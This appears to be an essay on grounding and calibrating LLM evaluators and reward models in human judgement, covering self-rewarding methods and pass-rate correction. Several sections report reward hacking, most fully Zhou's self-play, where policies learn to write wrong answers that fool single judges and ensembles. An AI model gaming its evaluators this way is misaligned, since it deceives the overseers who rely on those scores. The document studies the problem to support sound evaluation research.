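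Panels deal with a different part of the problem. If each of n people has an independent error of size s, and all of them share an error of size b, the uncertainty of the panel's average is

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n} + b^2}$$

If s is the 1.6 points that Zhang and colleagues found for one researcher, and b is 0.44, the rise in their control idea, then nine people give an uncertainty of 0.69 points and a hundred give 0.47. The uncertainty stays above 0.44 however many people join. A larger panel reduces errors from individual moods and slips, but not errors from a drift that everyone shares or a misleading argument that everyone accepts.

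The most promising reply is to define the reference as a procedure, which JCGM's vocabulary already allows. The news service could define quality as the choice that a majority of five trained editors would make after reading the full article, with the two summaries in random order and no indication of who wrote them. The instructions stay fixed when new editors replace the old ones. Another organisation could repeat the procedure with its own editors, and the service could compare the results to find out how much its particular editors matter.

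If the procedure defines quality, a panel that falls for a false figure is right by definition, just as the old kilogram prototype weighed exactly one kilogram by definition even if its mass drifted. The procedure therefore has to block known human errors. For example, reading the article before the summary lets editors form a view before a persuasive text can influence them, as the untimed readers did in the reading task. Ghafouri and colleagues give three conditions for valid answers that can serve as a checklist: people share an understanding of the question, they hold a lasting view, and the way of asking doesn't distort it. The greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100 fails the second condition, and a good procedure would let people say they have no preference.

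### When people change their minds for good reasons

Suppose that in March the editors like summaries of medical studies that state the finding plainly. In May, the data behind a famous drug trial turn out to have been invented. By June the editors prefer summaries that mention how many patients took part and who paid for the research, and they reject many of the plain summaries they chose in March. Their preferences changed because they learned something, so the evaluator should follow them.

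Repeated controls clearly show this change, but not whether it is an improvement. A larger panel would only measure the change more precisely. If the service applies the correction that Zhang and colleagues used, it will subtract the editors' new view as though it were a change of mood. For example, if the policy has started to include patient numbers, the summaries are better by the new standard, but the corrected figure would omit part of that gain.

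A reference by procedure handles this better, as long as the service can revise the procedure openly. The service could write a new version of the guidelines that requires patient numbers and funding, then have the panel judge the same summaries under both versions. The difference in the results measures the change in standard, and the service can use it to connect March scores with June scores. Metrologists do something similar when they revise the agreed value of the kilogram. Their task is easier because opinions don't affect a balance's readings, whereas it is uncertain whether editors can faithfully apply a standard they now think is wrong.

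Someone still has to decide whether the reason for the change is good, but some evidence can help. A real lesson about medical research should change verdicts on medical summaries but not on football reports, while a general rise in strictness would affect both. Editors who hear about the invented data for the first time should change their verdicts in the same direction as their colleagues did. The origin of the change matters most. The news of the fraud came from outside the service. If readers had instead grown fond of a phrase that the policy repeats in every summary, the policy would have shifted the standard used to judge it, and the service would have a reason to keep the old standard.

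Human judgement can therefore serve as a reference only for a stated purpose and period, with an uncertainty that includes how much the judgements drift over that period. For some tasks, it shouldn't be used as the reference.

### Tests, proofs and observed outcomes

Some work can be checked without asking people for a judgement each time. A program passes its tests or fails them, a proof checker accepts or rejects each step of a proof, and a forecast comes true or doesn't. Mood and confident phrasing don't affect these results. But as Yang and colleagues note, human influence remains in the answer or test suite that someone attached to the task. People also decide whether a formal statement expresses the theorem they care about. The chain of comparisons still leads back to human judgement, through a decision that someone made once and wrote down.

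Training on outcomes can turn a poor evaluator into a good one. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), a model predicted which of two machine-learning programs would perform better. Training it on the results of real runs raised its accuracy from 54.5% to 79.4%. On pairs with at least one program absent from training, its accuracy was still 77.2%.

A few reliable answers may be enough to stop a policy from exploiting its evaluator. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy whose reward came from an evaluator model's answers to questions about the policy's solutions. After long training, the policy learned to make the evaluator approve wrong solutions, and accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to 10% of the problems prevented the collapse, and so did giving it the answers to 1%. Those answers came from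 an answer key to problems with definite answers, so the 1% figure is not an estimate of how many human labels an evaluator of summaries would need.

Small error rates can matter a great deal. *RLVP* (2026) trained a policy that was failing every task, so it could learn only from penalties for breaking rules. Penalties from an exact automatic rule worked in every run. The policy learned nothing from a learned critic that caught every violation but also raised false alarms about 6% of the time. A frozen critic gave the same result, which suggests that the false alarms were the cause rather than drift in the critic.

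An automatic check covers only what its designer thought to test. Wen and colleagues rewarded a programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because people tended to check programs in about that way. Human approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, but correctness, judged by the full set of about 34 tests per problem, barely changed. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained agents to operate a computer. Rewards from fixed rules produced the highest success on the training tasks, but agents trained with a learned judge succeeded 3.3 percentage points more often on separate test tasks. Each group had only 12 to 24 tasks, so the agents trained with fixed rules may have learned to satisfy those particular rules instead of learning the skill.

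### The critic in Kimi K2

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to extend the reliability of automatic checks to tasks that can't be checked automatically. For open-ended requests such as creative writing, its 2025 language model Kimi K2 acted as both policy and critic, writing several responses and then comparing them in pairs against written criteria. Some criteria expressed Moonshot's general values, some were meant to stop the model from exploiting the reward, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of request. Before this stage, Moonshot had trained the critic on a mixture of preference datasets to give it an initial ability to judge.

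During reinforcement learning, K2 also worked on problems with checkable answers, including mathematics and programming. Moonshot used these attempts and their results to keep updating the critic so that its standards would keep up with the policy, a process it describes as a closed loop. The idea is that a critic that keeps learning to recognise correct mathematics will also become a better judge of essays.

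In measurement terms, Moonshot repeatedly adjusted the critic against a good reference for one kind of work and then used it on another. The thermocouple with a metal ingot inside is similarly corrected at one temperature, the ingot's melting point, but engineers can use physics to predict its error at other temperatures. Nobody has a comparable theory that connects the critic's errors about algebra with its errors about prose.

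Some of what a critic learns from checkable tasks could plausibly transfer to judging writing. For example, a critic that gets better at following an argument might detect more often that a summary contradicts its article. Other faults could survive any number of updates. Mathematics problems won't correct a preference for long summaries, because a right answer counts as right whatever its length. The human grounding for taste came from the initial preference data and the written criteria, and updates don't renew it as they do the grounding for checkable tasks. A developer would need human verdicts on essays to find out whether the critic's judgement of them had drifted.

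Moonshot's next report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), is more explicit about the division of labour. In chat, programming, search and other work, developers added learned evaluators on top of the verified rewards to grade qualities that are hard to express as rules, including helpfulness, a suitable level of detail, relevance to the context and the appearance of the output. Moonshot also used several alternative sets of criteria to make it harder for the policy to exploit any one of them. This should help when the criteria are flawed, but less so when the flaw is in the model that applies them, since the same misreading can affect every set.

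Checking only whether answers are correct also gives them the same reward regardless of the quality of their reasoning. To separate correct answers, *AudioRSI* (2026), a method for training models to reason about sound, also has the model compare the reasoning behind them, but this learned judge then needs checking too. Written criteria can also omit something important, which *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes from a judge misapplying them. To find omissions, the researchers looked for responses that strong judges favoured under the criteria but rated worse overall without them. Those judges were models, so the comparison can't show which omissions people would have noticed.

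The news service could automatically check that every number in a summary appears in the article, that quotations match word for word, and that the length is within limits. It would then no longer need to pay editors to look for such mistakes, but they would still have to judge whether the summary picked the number that matters.

### Work that people cannot judge unaided

Sometimes there is no automatic check and people can't judge the work either, because it is too difficult or too long. Suppose the service summarises a 4,000-page public inquiry. An editor with an hour to spare is in much the same position as the readers who had three minutes for a long passage, and her verdict may depend mostly on how convincing the summary sounds.

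A model could help by finding the passages that bear on each claim. The editor can confirm that those passages support the summary, but she can't tell whether the model left out a passage that contradicts it. The reference now depends partly on the model, so its uncertainty should include the model's errors. If the evaluator is built from the same model, both may overlook the same things, and the check becomes much less independent. Having models argue opposite sides before a judge might reveal omissions, but the judge would then need grounding too.

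The service can calibrate the assisted procedure before relying on it. It could pay editors to read several shorter inquiries in full, then compare their verdicts with those of other editors who had only an hour and the helper. If the assisted editors are wrong one time in ten, the service can include that error rate in its uncertainty. But the rate comes from inquiries short enough to read in full, so applying it to 4,000 pages is an extrapolation. A summary by a policy that has trained against the assisted editors may also be harder to judge than the ones in the trial.

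Waiting for results is sometimes also an option. Zhang and colleagues measured how good research ideas seemed to experts, and noted that carrying out every idea would be too expensive. Carrying out a few would still give a reference that doesn't depend on first impressions, but it might arrive years later, after the evaluator that scored the ideas had gone through hundreds of update rounds.

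## What an evaluator can learn from its own verdicts

Results that take years arrive too late for an evaluator that retrains every week, and people can't label everything its policy writes, so researchers have looked for ways to produce training labels without human labelers. Some methods use the evaluator's own verdict as the label, which can't show that the verdict was wrong. Others base the label on how the two answers being compared were produced. For example, if a model wrote one answer to be worse, the other is labeled better. Such labels will sometimes differ from the evaluator's verdict, so the evaluator can learn from them.

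### Two methods from 2024

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used a single model as both policy and evaluator. They started from Meta's Llama 2 70B and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers to requests and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer out of 5. People had ranked the answers in those examples, and a model wrote the scores and the reasons for them. The team kept these only where the order of the scores matched the human ranking.

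After that, the team added no new human labels. In each round, a separate fixed model wrote new requests, and the model in training wrote four answers to each and scored every answer three times. The team averaged the scores and made the highest- and lowest-scoring answers a preference pair, unless their scores were equal. It then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely without a separate reward model. The retrained model was also the evaluator for the next round.

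Yuan and colleagues tested the evaluator on stored human rankings held out of training. Before training on the scoring examples, its ordering of a pair of answers matched the human ordering 65.1% of the time. The examples raised this to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training raised it to 80.4% and then 81.7%. The human-ranked examples therefore added 13.6 points, and training on the model's own verdicts added 3.0.

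Those 3.0 points reflect real agreement with people, but the test was narrow because people wrote all the ranked answers. The model's own answers more than doubled in average length over the same two rounds, and an evaluator that had started to overrate its own long answers could still have scored 81.7%. The authors also compared the model's answers to 50 requests with a baseline's, without knowing which was which, and preferred the later versions more often. This is fresh human evidence that the policy improved, but the test was small and the authors were the judges.

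Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, labelled each pair of answers by how it was constructed. They took 20,582 human-written requests and had a model answer each one normally. The model then wrote a related but different request and a good answer to it. That second answer should be the worse response to the original request. The news service could do the same by pairing a summary of an article about a hospital closure with a polished summary of an article about a new hospital wing.

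The evaluator judged each pair 15 times and gave its reasons. Wang and colleagues kept one judgement that matched the built-in label and discarded the pair if none did. They trained a fresh copy of the starting model on the judgements they kept, and used that model to judge the pairs in the next round.

Over five rounds, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for evaluators, rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. Agreement with stored human votes on MT-Bench rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%, though there may have been little room to improve, since GPT-4 reached only 79.1%. On a third test, which used human ratings from the HelpSteer2 collection, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. Learning to recognise an answer to the wrong question evidently helped with some human judgements, but less than the RewardBench result alone would suggest.

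### SAVE and J-Zero

SAVE, the method in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, updates a reward model while a policy trains against it. For each request, the reward model predicts the average score of the policy's answers. The policy then writes a group of answers, and the method labels those that score above the prediction as good and those below it as bad, dropping any that score too close to the prediction. The update pushes the scores of good answers further above the prediction and those of bad answers further below it. The paper calls the predicted average an "anchor", but it comes from the reward model itself, not from an anchor set of human-labelled items.

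SAVE started from a reward model that Liu, Zeng and colleagues introduced in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). They trained it on 26 million preference pairs that models had selected and relabelled, using human-verified examples as a guide. Its average accuracy on six tests rose from 76.0% to 77.3% with one policy and to 76.7% with a weaker one. On PPE Preference, which consists of stored human preferences, accuracy rose from 68.4% to 68.6% with the first policy and fell to 67.5% with the weaker one. The changes on PPE Preference are too small to interpret, because Liu and colleagues measured 69.1% for the same starting model on that test, which differs from SAVE's starting figure by about as much as SAVE changed it.

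Simpler self-labelling did worse. Training the reward model on its highest- and lowest-scoring answers left average accuracy at about 76%. According to the paper, this forces the two scores apart even when both answers are equally good, so the model learns superficial differences. Using the group's actual average instead of the predicted one lowered accuracy to about 69%, so one apparently minor choice in how a method labels its own data can evidently reduce accuracy substantially.

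Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, avoid using the evaluator's scores as labels. Their method has a challenger that writes tasks, a solver that answers them and a judge that scores the answers. The challenger earns more when the solver scores badly, so it learns to write harder tasks. After both have trained, the judge learns from two kinds of pair:

- The solver and the challenger answer the same task. The label favours the solver, because only the solver has trained to answer well.
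- The solver answers a task once in a single attempt and once in parts, which the challenger combines. The label favours the combined answer, because smaller questions are easier to get right.

These labels can contradict the judge, but they can be wrong. Chu and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, compare the answers in each pair. It preferred the solver's answer to the challenger's 87.9% of the time at first and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder for both. It preferred the combined answer only 21.1% of the time in the first round, less than half the time until the fourth, and 70% to 80% of the time later. Since the judge trained on equal numbers of each kind of pair, only a little over half of its first labels were right by this measure. The check came from a model, so it doesn't show how often people would have agreed with the labels.

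The self-evolution "from zero data" in J-Zero's full title describes the training loop but not the judge, which starts as a larger reward model from the same Skywork family that SAVE used. A great deal of human preference data had therefore shaped the judge before the first round.

### From expert labels to automatic ones

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) moved gradually from human to automatic labels. Its evaluator, called a verifier, reads a mathematical proof, lists its problems and scores it. A complete proof gets 1, one with minor errors gets 0.5 and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. Experts scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier was trained to match their scores.

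This left a loophole, because a verifier that gave a flawed proof the right score earned full reward even if the errors it listed did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts also grade the verifier's written analyses, and trained a second evaluator on those grades to check whether the reported errors are real and justify the score.

As the policy's proofs became harder to assess, the team turned this arrangement into a labelling procedure:

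1. The verifier analyses a proof many times independently.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the second evaluator checks the report several times, and the majority decides whether it stands.
3. If enough analyses with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score. If no reported problem stands, the proof gets a 1. In unclear cases the team discards the proof or sends it to experts.

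In the last two training rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. It works on the principle that checking a reported gap in a proof is easier than finding one, and that more attempts raise the chance of finding a real error. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks. Experts also graded the finished system's proofs for several competitions, including the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest, where it scored 118 out of 120.

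The most dangerous labels are the 1s, which give a proof full marks. If the verifier always misses a certain kind of error, repeating the analysis won't catch it. A proof with that error gets a 1, and the next verifier learns to accept the flawed step. Experts therefore need to check some proofs on which every analysis agreed, even though those seem to need it least.

### The human input that remains

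| Method | Human input at the start | Human labels during self-updating | Checks against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 3,200 written answers; 1,630 scoring examples filtered by human rankings | None | Stored rankings; the authors' own comparison on 50 requests |
| Wang and colleagues | 20,582 written requests | None | Stored votes and ratings |
| *The Flip Side of RLHF* (SAVE) | A reward model trained on human-guided preference data | None | Stored preferences |
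| Chu and colleagues (J-Zero) | A reward model from the same family | None | None reported |
| Shao and colleagues | Experts' scores for proofs and for analyses of proofs | Experts' labels until the last two rounds | Experts checked automatic labels and graded final proofs |

Human input also includes the instructions on what an evaluator should look for. When Yuan and colleagues gave their starting model a different scoring prompt, its agreement with the human rankings fell from 65.1% to 26.6%.

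Yang and colleagues sort training methods into five levels by how much people still supply, from judging every output to almost nothing, and caution that the levels do not measure reliability. The methods with "None" in the middle column still have human grounding, but people supplied all of it before the first round.

### Why a developer might still prefer self-updating

The best argument for updating an evaluator on model-made labels is that freezing it can be worse. Chu and colleagues ran J-Zero with a frozen judge and with a co-trained one. The two runs improved together for three rounds, then the run with the frozen judge levelled off, while the run with the co-trained judge was still improving in the tenth round. The co-trained run finished 1.66 points higher on tasks with automatic checks (54.38 against 52.72) and 4.44 points higher on open-ended tasks such as creative writing (20.81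 against 16.37).

Chu and colleagues explain that the solver eventually became good enough that the frozen judge could no longer tell its better answers from its worse ones. The co-trained judge did get better at recognising good answers written in a plainer style. RM-Bench, another test with known labels, includes hard pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style. The judge's accuracy on these rose from 85.1% to 89.9%, while its accuracy on pairs where the better answer also looks better fell by less than a point. Self-updating therefore doesn't always worsen a bias towards polished writing.

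The evidence is weaker for open-ended tasks, where the gain was largest. Two other language models, one from the same Qwen family as the solver, scored those answers and may share preferences with J-Zero's judge. Chu and colleagues also used the benchmark scores to decide when to stop training, so the scores were no longer an independent check. The frozen judge's limited ability may not fully explain the plateau, because the open-ended score was higher, at 19.58, when they replaced that judge with a smaller frozen one.

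The experiment also had no version in which people labelled fresh outputs for the judge, so it can't show whether model-made labels are nearly as good as human ones or merely better than no update. The gain of 1.66 points, which is based mostly on answer keys, is good evidence that a frozen judge can limit how much a policy improves. We don't know whether people would have noticed the other 4.44 points.

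### What the convergence theorem proves

Consistency means that an evaluator's verdicts agree with one another, for example when it sees a pair twice, in reverse order, or again after retraining. Grounding means that the verdicts depend on something the evaluator can't change, such as readers' choices or an answer key. A developer without fresh human labels can still use consistency checks to find some errors, because an evaluator that contradicts itself about a fixed question must be wrong at least once. But these checks miss any error that the evaluator makes every time.

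Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that a certain kind of self-training converges. In their model of the process, the reward for an answer y to a request x is the logarithm of the probability that the current policy gives it:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

An answer therefore gets a higher reward when the policy was already more likely to generate it. In each round, the policy generates pairs of answers and is trained to increase this reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its previous version.

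Suppose a policy can write only a long or a short summary of an article, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and readers prefer the short one. If the reward and the penalty have equal weight, squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the best next policy. Three rounds of this, with no feedback from readers, turn the policy's slight preference for the long summary into near certainty, as its probability rises from 0.60 to 0.69, 0.84 and then 0.96.

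The theorem bounds how often the final policy lacks confidence in its own favourite answer. Let y* be the answer that the policy considers most likely after T rounds, and let each round use n examples. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of requests on which y* has a probability of at most 1 − δ is no larger than

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\;\bigl(1+\sqrt{nc}\bigr)^{-(T-1)/2}\right)$$

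κ₀ measures how uncertain the policy was at the start. If the policy gave its most likely answer a probability of 1% on every request, κ₀ would be 100. The constant c is the lowest probability that any most likely answer has in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the runner-up. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as T grows, so a policy that started out uncertain soon becomes about as confident as one that started out confident. More examples per round reduce what remains.

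In the bound, y* is whatever the policy itself favours, regardless of the right answer or any person's preference. The policy that became 96% sure of the wrong summary therefore counts as a success. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference". They describe a later stage of efficient learning, but even there they bound the policy's confidence in its own favourite. The theorem shows that this form of self-training leads to consistency, but it doesn't guarantee that the training will correct a policy that starts with the wrong favourite.

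Consistency can still be valuable when a model's most common answer is usually right. A model that solves a problem in six attempts out of ten would do better if it always gave its most common answer, which may explain why such rewards have, as Fu and colleagues note, worked well on reasoning tasks. Someone has to check the answers to find out whether the most common one is usually right. The theorem also doesn't directly cover the other methods here. Yuan's evaluator gives scores according to written instructions, and the labels in *Self-Taught Evaluators* and J-Zero come from how the answers were produced.

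### When self-play makes errors more convincing

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured what happens when a policy trains on its own verdicts and the answers it favours are often wrong. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each training problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with single-number answers. The model then judged its answers without seeing the correct one, and DPO made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Zhou used an automatic answer check only to measure the policy and the judge, and kept it hidden from both.

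To leave room for errors, Zhou made the policy answer in a short format that suppressed its reasoning, so it got only about a fifth of the problems right. Over two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94 on 1,319 test problems, averaged over three runs, but accuracy stayed near 0.20. A developer who saw only the judge's figures would have concluded that the policy was solving almost all the problems.

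The policy learned to write wrong answers that were more convincing even to the original judge. The same model wrote and judged the answers, so the judge could also have become more lenient during training. To separate the two effects, Zhou gave the new wrong answers to the original judge on a subset of 128 problems. It accepted 89% of them, compared with 65% of the wrong answers from before training. The wrong answers that passed were also shorter on average than before, so a check for excessive length would not have caught them. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed and accuracy rose by about 0.03.

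Judges from other developers also accepted more wrong answers after training. A Llama judge's acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma judge's rose from 76% to 92%. When Zhou required the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to all approve an answer, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and an average of 65% over three runs. Much of this failure comes from each judge's own leniency. In the 55% run, three equally lenient judges with unrelated errors would have unanimously accepted about 497 wrong answers, compared with the actual 581.

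Training against the ensemble did not help either. The policy learned to satisfy all three judges, which together accepted 73% of its wrong answers, up from 41%. A larger Qwen judge not used in training accepted 85%, up from 56%. A panel of models is therefore a poor substitute for an outside reference if the policy can train against what the models have in common.

Self-play does not always end this way. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with a Gemma model as both policy and judge. The pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 in three runs, without a matching rise in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two. A developer who tried the method only once could easily have seen no rise and concluded that it was safe.

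### How large the gap can get

The gap between pass rate and accuracy has a simple upper limit. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The pass rate is then a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f. Subtracting a gives

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)f - am \le 1-a$$

If 20% of answers are correct, the judge can overstate accuracy by at most 80 percentage points, and if 90% are correct, by at most 10. This limit holds for any judge, including a human one, because reported accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Zhou's experiments show how close self-play can come to this limit.

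| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, short format, 4B model | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Mathematics, short format, 8B model | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Mathematics with written reasoning, 4B model | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers, 4B model | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

Where accuracy was high, the gap was small or even negative. Self-updating is therefore less risky on tasks the policy has nearly mastered, but that doesn't make the judge reliable. In the setting with written reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, though there were few wrong answers to accept. If the developer moved the policy to harder problems, the same judge could overstate the policy's accuracy by much more.

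### Making the judge answer first

The Qwen judge solved 93% of these problems on its own, but seeing the policy's answer seems to have drawn it towards agreement. Zhou first told the judge to recompute the solution independently and reject the answer if uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. That share fell to 1.2% when Zhou required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, even though the policy's answer was visible throughout.

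If a judge works out each answer independently and accepts only answers that match its own, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here. Under the earlier instruction, the false-positive rate was 71.9%, about ten times that, so the judge can't have been recomputing the answers independently, whatever its instructions were.

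The repair also worked during training. Zhou repeated the self-play, this time rewarding the policy when its answer matched the one the judge had reached without seeing the policy's. Across three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward prevented inflated scores, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

These results came from favourable conditions. The policy failed mostly because its format kept it from reasoning, while the judge could reason through the problem. When a policy at the limit of its ability fails, it fails because the problems are hard, and they will be hard for a judge built from the same model too. Zhou's programming experiment shows the difference. A small model wrote 16 programs for each problem, a judge selected among them, and hidden tests checked the result. Making the judge answer first reduced the gap from 0.378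 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, because most of the smaller judge's own programs were wrong.

### Tasks without a single right answer

The news service can't copy this repair directly. Two good summaries of the same article rarely match word for word, so a judge that accepted only its own summary would reject almost everything. Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work and suggests that a judge could commit to written criteria or executable tests instead of an answer.

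This is promising for the factual part of the job. Before seeing the policy's summary of the hospital closure, the evaluator could read the article and list what any summary must include, such as the closing date and where patients should go instead. Checking the summary against that list would make the evaluator harder to mislead with a confident false date, like the editors who read the article first. The service could also adapt Shao and colleagues' approach by having one model report errors in a summary and another check each report against the article. Since nobody has tested these adaptations on a policy that trains against them, the service would need its editors to measure how many errors get through.

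Built-in labels could extend the evaluator's training in a similar way. The service could change a number in a good summary or replace it with a summary of a different article, and no one would need to label the pair because the altered version is the worse one. This should make the evaluator better at catching wrong numbers and irrelevant text. It wouldn't help much in choosing between two accurate summaries of the same article, where readers might prefer one for its tone or for what it leaves out.

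On those questions, an evaluator that commits first is only stating its preference earlier. If it is biased towards length, it will put too many points on its list and mark down a short summary for omitting them. Nothing in the article would show that the list was too long, because the right length is whatever suits readers. To solve the problem independently, the evaluator would have to predict what readers would choose, and it can learn to do that only from people's choices.

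The limit on the gap still applies, with readers' approval in place of accuracy. Suppose the service's average score is 0.75 and readers would choose the policy's summaries 60% of the time. The evaluator then overstates quality by 0.15, and continued training against it could raise that to as much as 0.40 if readers' opinion of the summaries didn't change. But the service can't calculate either figure without first getting the 60% from readers.

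## How many human labels a check needs

The news service can estimate how often readers would choose its policy's summaries by asking readers about a random sample of them. The sample size it needs depends on how precise the estimate must be, and hardly at all on how many summaries the policy writes.

### The average error

Suppose a reader compares one of the policy's summaries with an average one by the editors. The verdict is 1 if the reader chooses the policy's summary and 0 otherwise, and the error is the evaluator's score minus the verdict. A score of 0.73 gives an error of either −0.27 or 0.73, so one comparison is very little evidence about the evaluator's accuracy. Over many comparisons, the average error settles near zero if the scores are right on average, and above zero if the evaluator overrates the policy.

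If single errors have a standard deviation of s, the average of n independent errors has a standard error of s/√n. It lands within two standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time. For a margin of m, the service therefore needs

$$n = \left(\frac{2s}{m}\right)^2$$

With s = 0.4, a margin of 0.05 requires 256 labels and a margin of 0.03 requires about 711. Halving the margin quadruples the number of labels required.

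The 0.4 is an assumption. When readers split evenly, their verdicts have a standard deviation of 0.5. The errors are that large if the scores predict nothing, and smaller if they predict readers' choices fairly well. The service could estimate s from its first 50 labels and then decide how many more to buy.

To find out whether the ten-week rise from 0.60 to 0.75 was real, the service could label 256 summaries from the start of the period and 256 from the end. The difference between the two average errors would have a margin of 0.07, which is small enough to show whether most of the rise is real. If the service repeated the comparison every week, it would need a stricter test, because each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm.

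These figures are numbers of comparisons, and the number of votes each comparison needs depends on what quality means. If it means the majority choice of five editors, 256 comparisons take 1,280 votes. If it means the share of readers who would choose the summary, one reader per summary is enough, and asking one reader about each of five summaries is more useful than asking five readers about one. The summaries must also be a random sample of what the policy currently writes. Ten summaries of the same article may share an error, in which case they provide less information than ten independent summaries.

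More labels don't reduce uncertainty in the reference. In the service's calibration chain, the expert panel and the annotators each contributed a standard uncertainty of 0.02. Combining these with the 0.025 sampling error from 256 labels gives a standard uncertainty of 0.038. Another 455 labels would only reduce that to 0.032.

### Correcting a pass rate

Some evaluators give a verdict of pass or fail instead of a score. Suppose the service's evaluator also decides whether each summary is fit to publish, and passes 70% of them. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of fit summaries that it passes, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of unfit summaries that it rejects. If θ is the true share of fit summaries, the pass rate is

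$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen solved this equation for θ to correct the results of medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply their formula to LLM judges:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the service gets a corrected pass rate of (0.70 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 − 1), or 0.714. The raw pass rate was close to this only because the wrong passes and wrong failures almost cancelled out. If 20% of the summaries were fit, the same evaluator would pass 34%.

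The service needs human labels to estimate the sensitivity and specificity. If editors judge m₁ fit and m₀ unfit summaries, and the evaluator has scored so many others that the pass rate is practically certain, the corrected estimate has a variance of about

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left(\theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}\right)$$

where J stands for q₀ + q₁ − 1, the denominator of the correction.

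A random sample of 200 summaries would contain about 143 fit and 57 unfit, which gives a margin of 0.067. If the service ignored the evaluator and just counted how many of the 200 the editors passed, the margin would be 0.064, so the evaluator's verdicts on thousands of other summaries add no precision.

Lee and colleagues found the same with real judges. They used stored human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. For all seven LLM judges they tested, human votes alone would have given a lower variance than the corrected verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges to making the correction worthwhile. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini did.

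One of their examples needs about 200 labels for a 95% interval less than 0.1 wide. The number is this low because the corrected accuracy is zero, so the sensitivity term drops out and the interval is cut off at zero on one side. With the same judge and a pass rate of 0.70, the variance formula gives roughly 540 labels.

The correction is more useful when the quality of the summaries changes. If the share of fit summaries rises from 60% to 80%, the service can keep using its old estimates of sensitivity and specificity, as long as the evaluator makes each kind of mistake at the same rate as before.

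### The cost of a stale calibration

Suppose the specificity has slipped to 0.6 since the service measured it. The evaluator now passes 40% of unfit summaries instead of 20%. The pass rate is still 0.70, and with its old calibration the service still reports 0.714. The current specificity gives

$$\frac{0.70 + 0.6 - 1}{0.9 + 0.6 - 1} = 0.60$$

The reported figure is 0.114 too high, well outside its margin of 0.067, and the uncorrected pass rate would have been closer to the truth. You can't detect the error from the pass rate, because it can stay at 70% if the summaries get worse while the evaluator becomes more lenient.

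Specificity can fall without any change in the evaluator. In Zhou's self-play experiment, the original judge's specificity dropped from 0.35 to 0.11 because the policy's wrong answers had become more convincing.

The correction also magnifies calibration errors. In the example, the slip lets through an extra 20% of the unfit summaries, which are 40% of the total, so it adds 0.08 to the pass rate. The formula divides this by J, which is 0.7 here, giving an error of 0.114. With a poor evaluator, J is close to zero and the error can be far larger.

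*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which sharing one calibration between two models made their comparison worse. The models answered biology questions from a benchmark, and its answer key served as the reference in place of human labels. Gemma 3 12B was more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B by 0.048, but an LLM judge's raw verdicts put Gemma behind by 0.127. Correcting the verdicts with a shared calibration put it behind by 0.330, with a 95% interval of 0.194 to 0.493. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Separate calibrations removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval, from −0.635 to 0.528, was too wide to show which model was more accurate.

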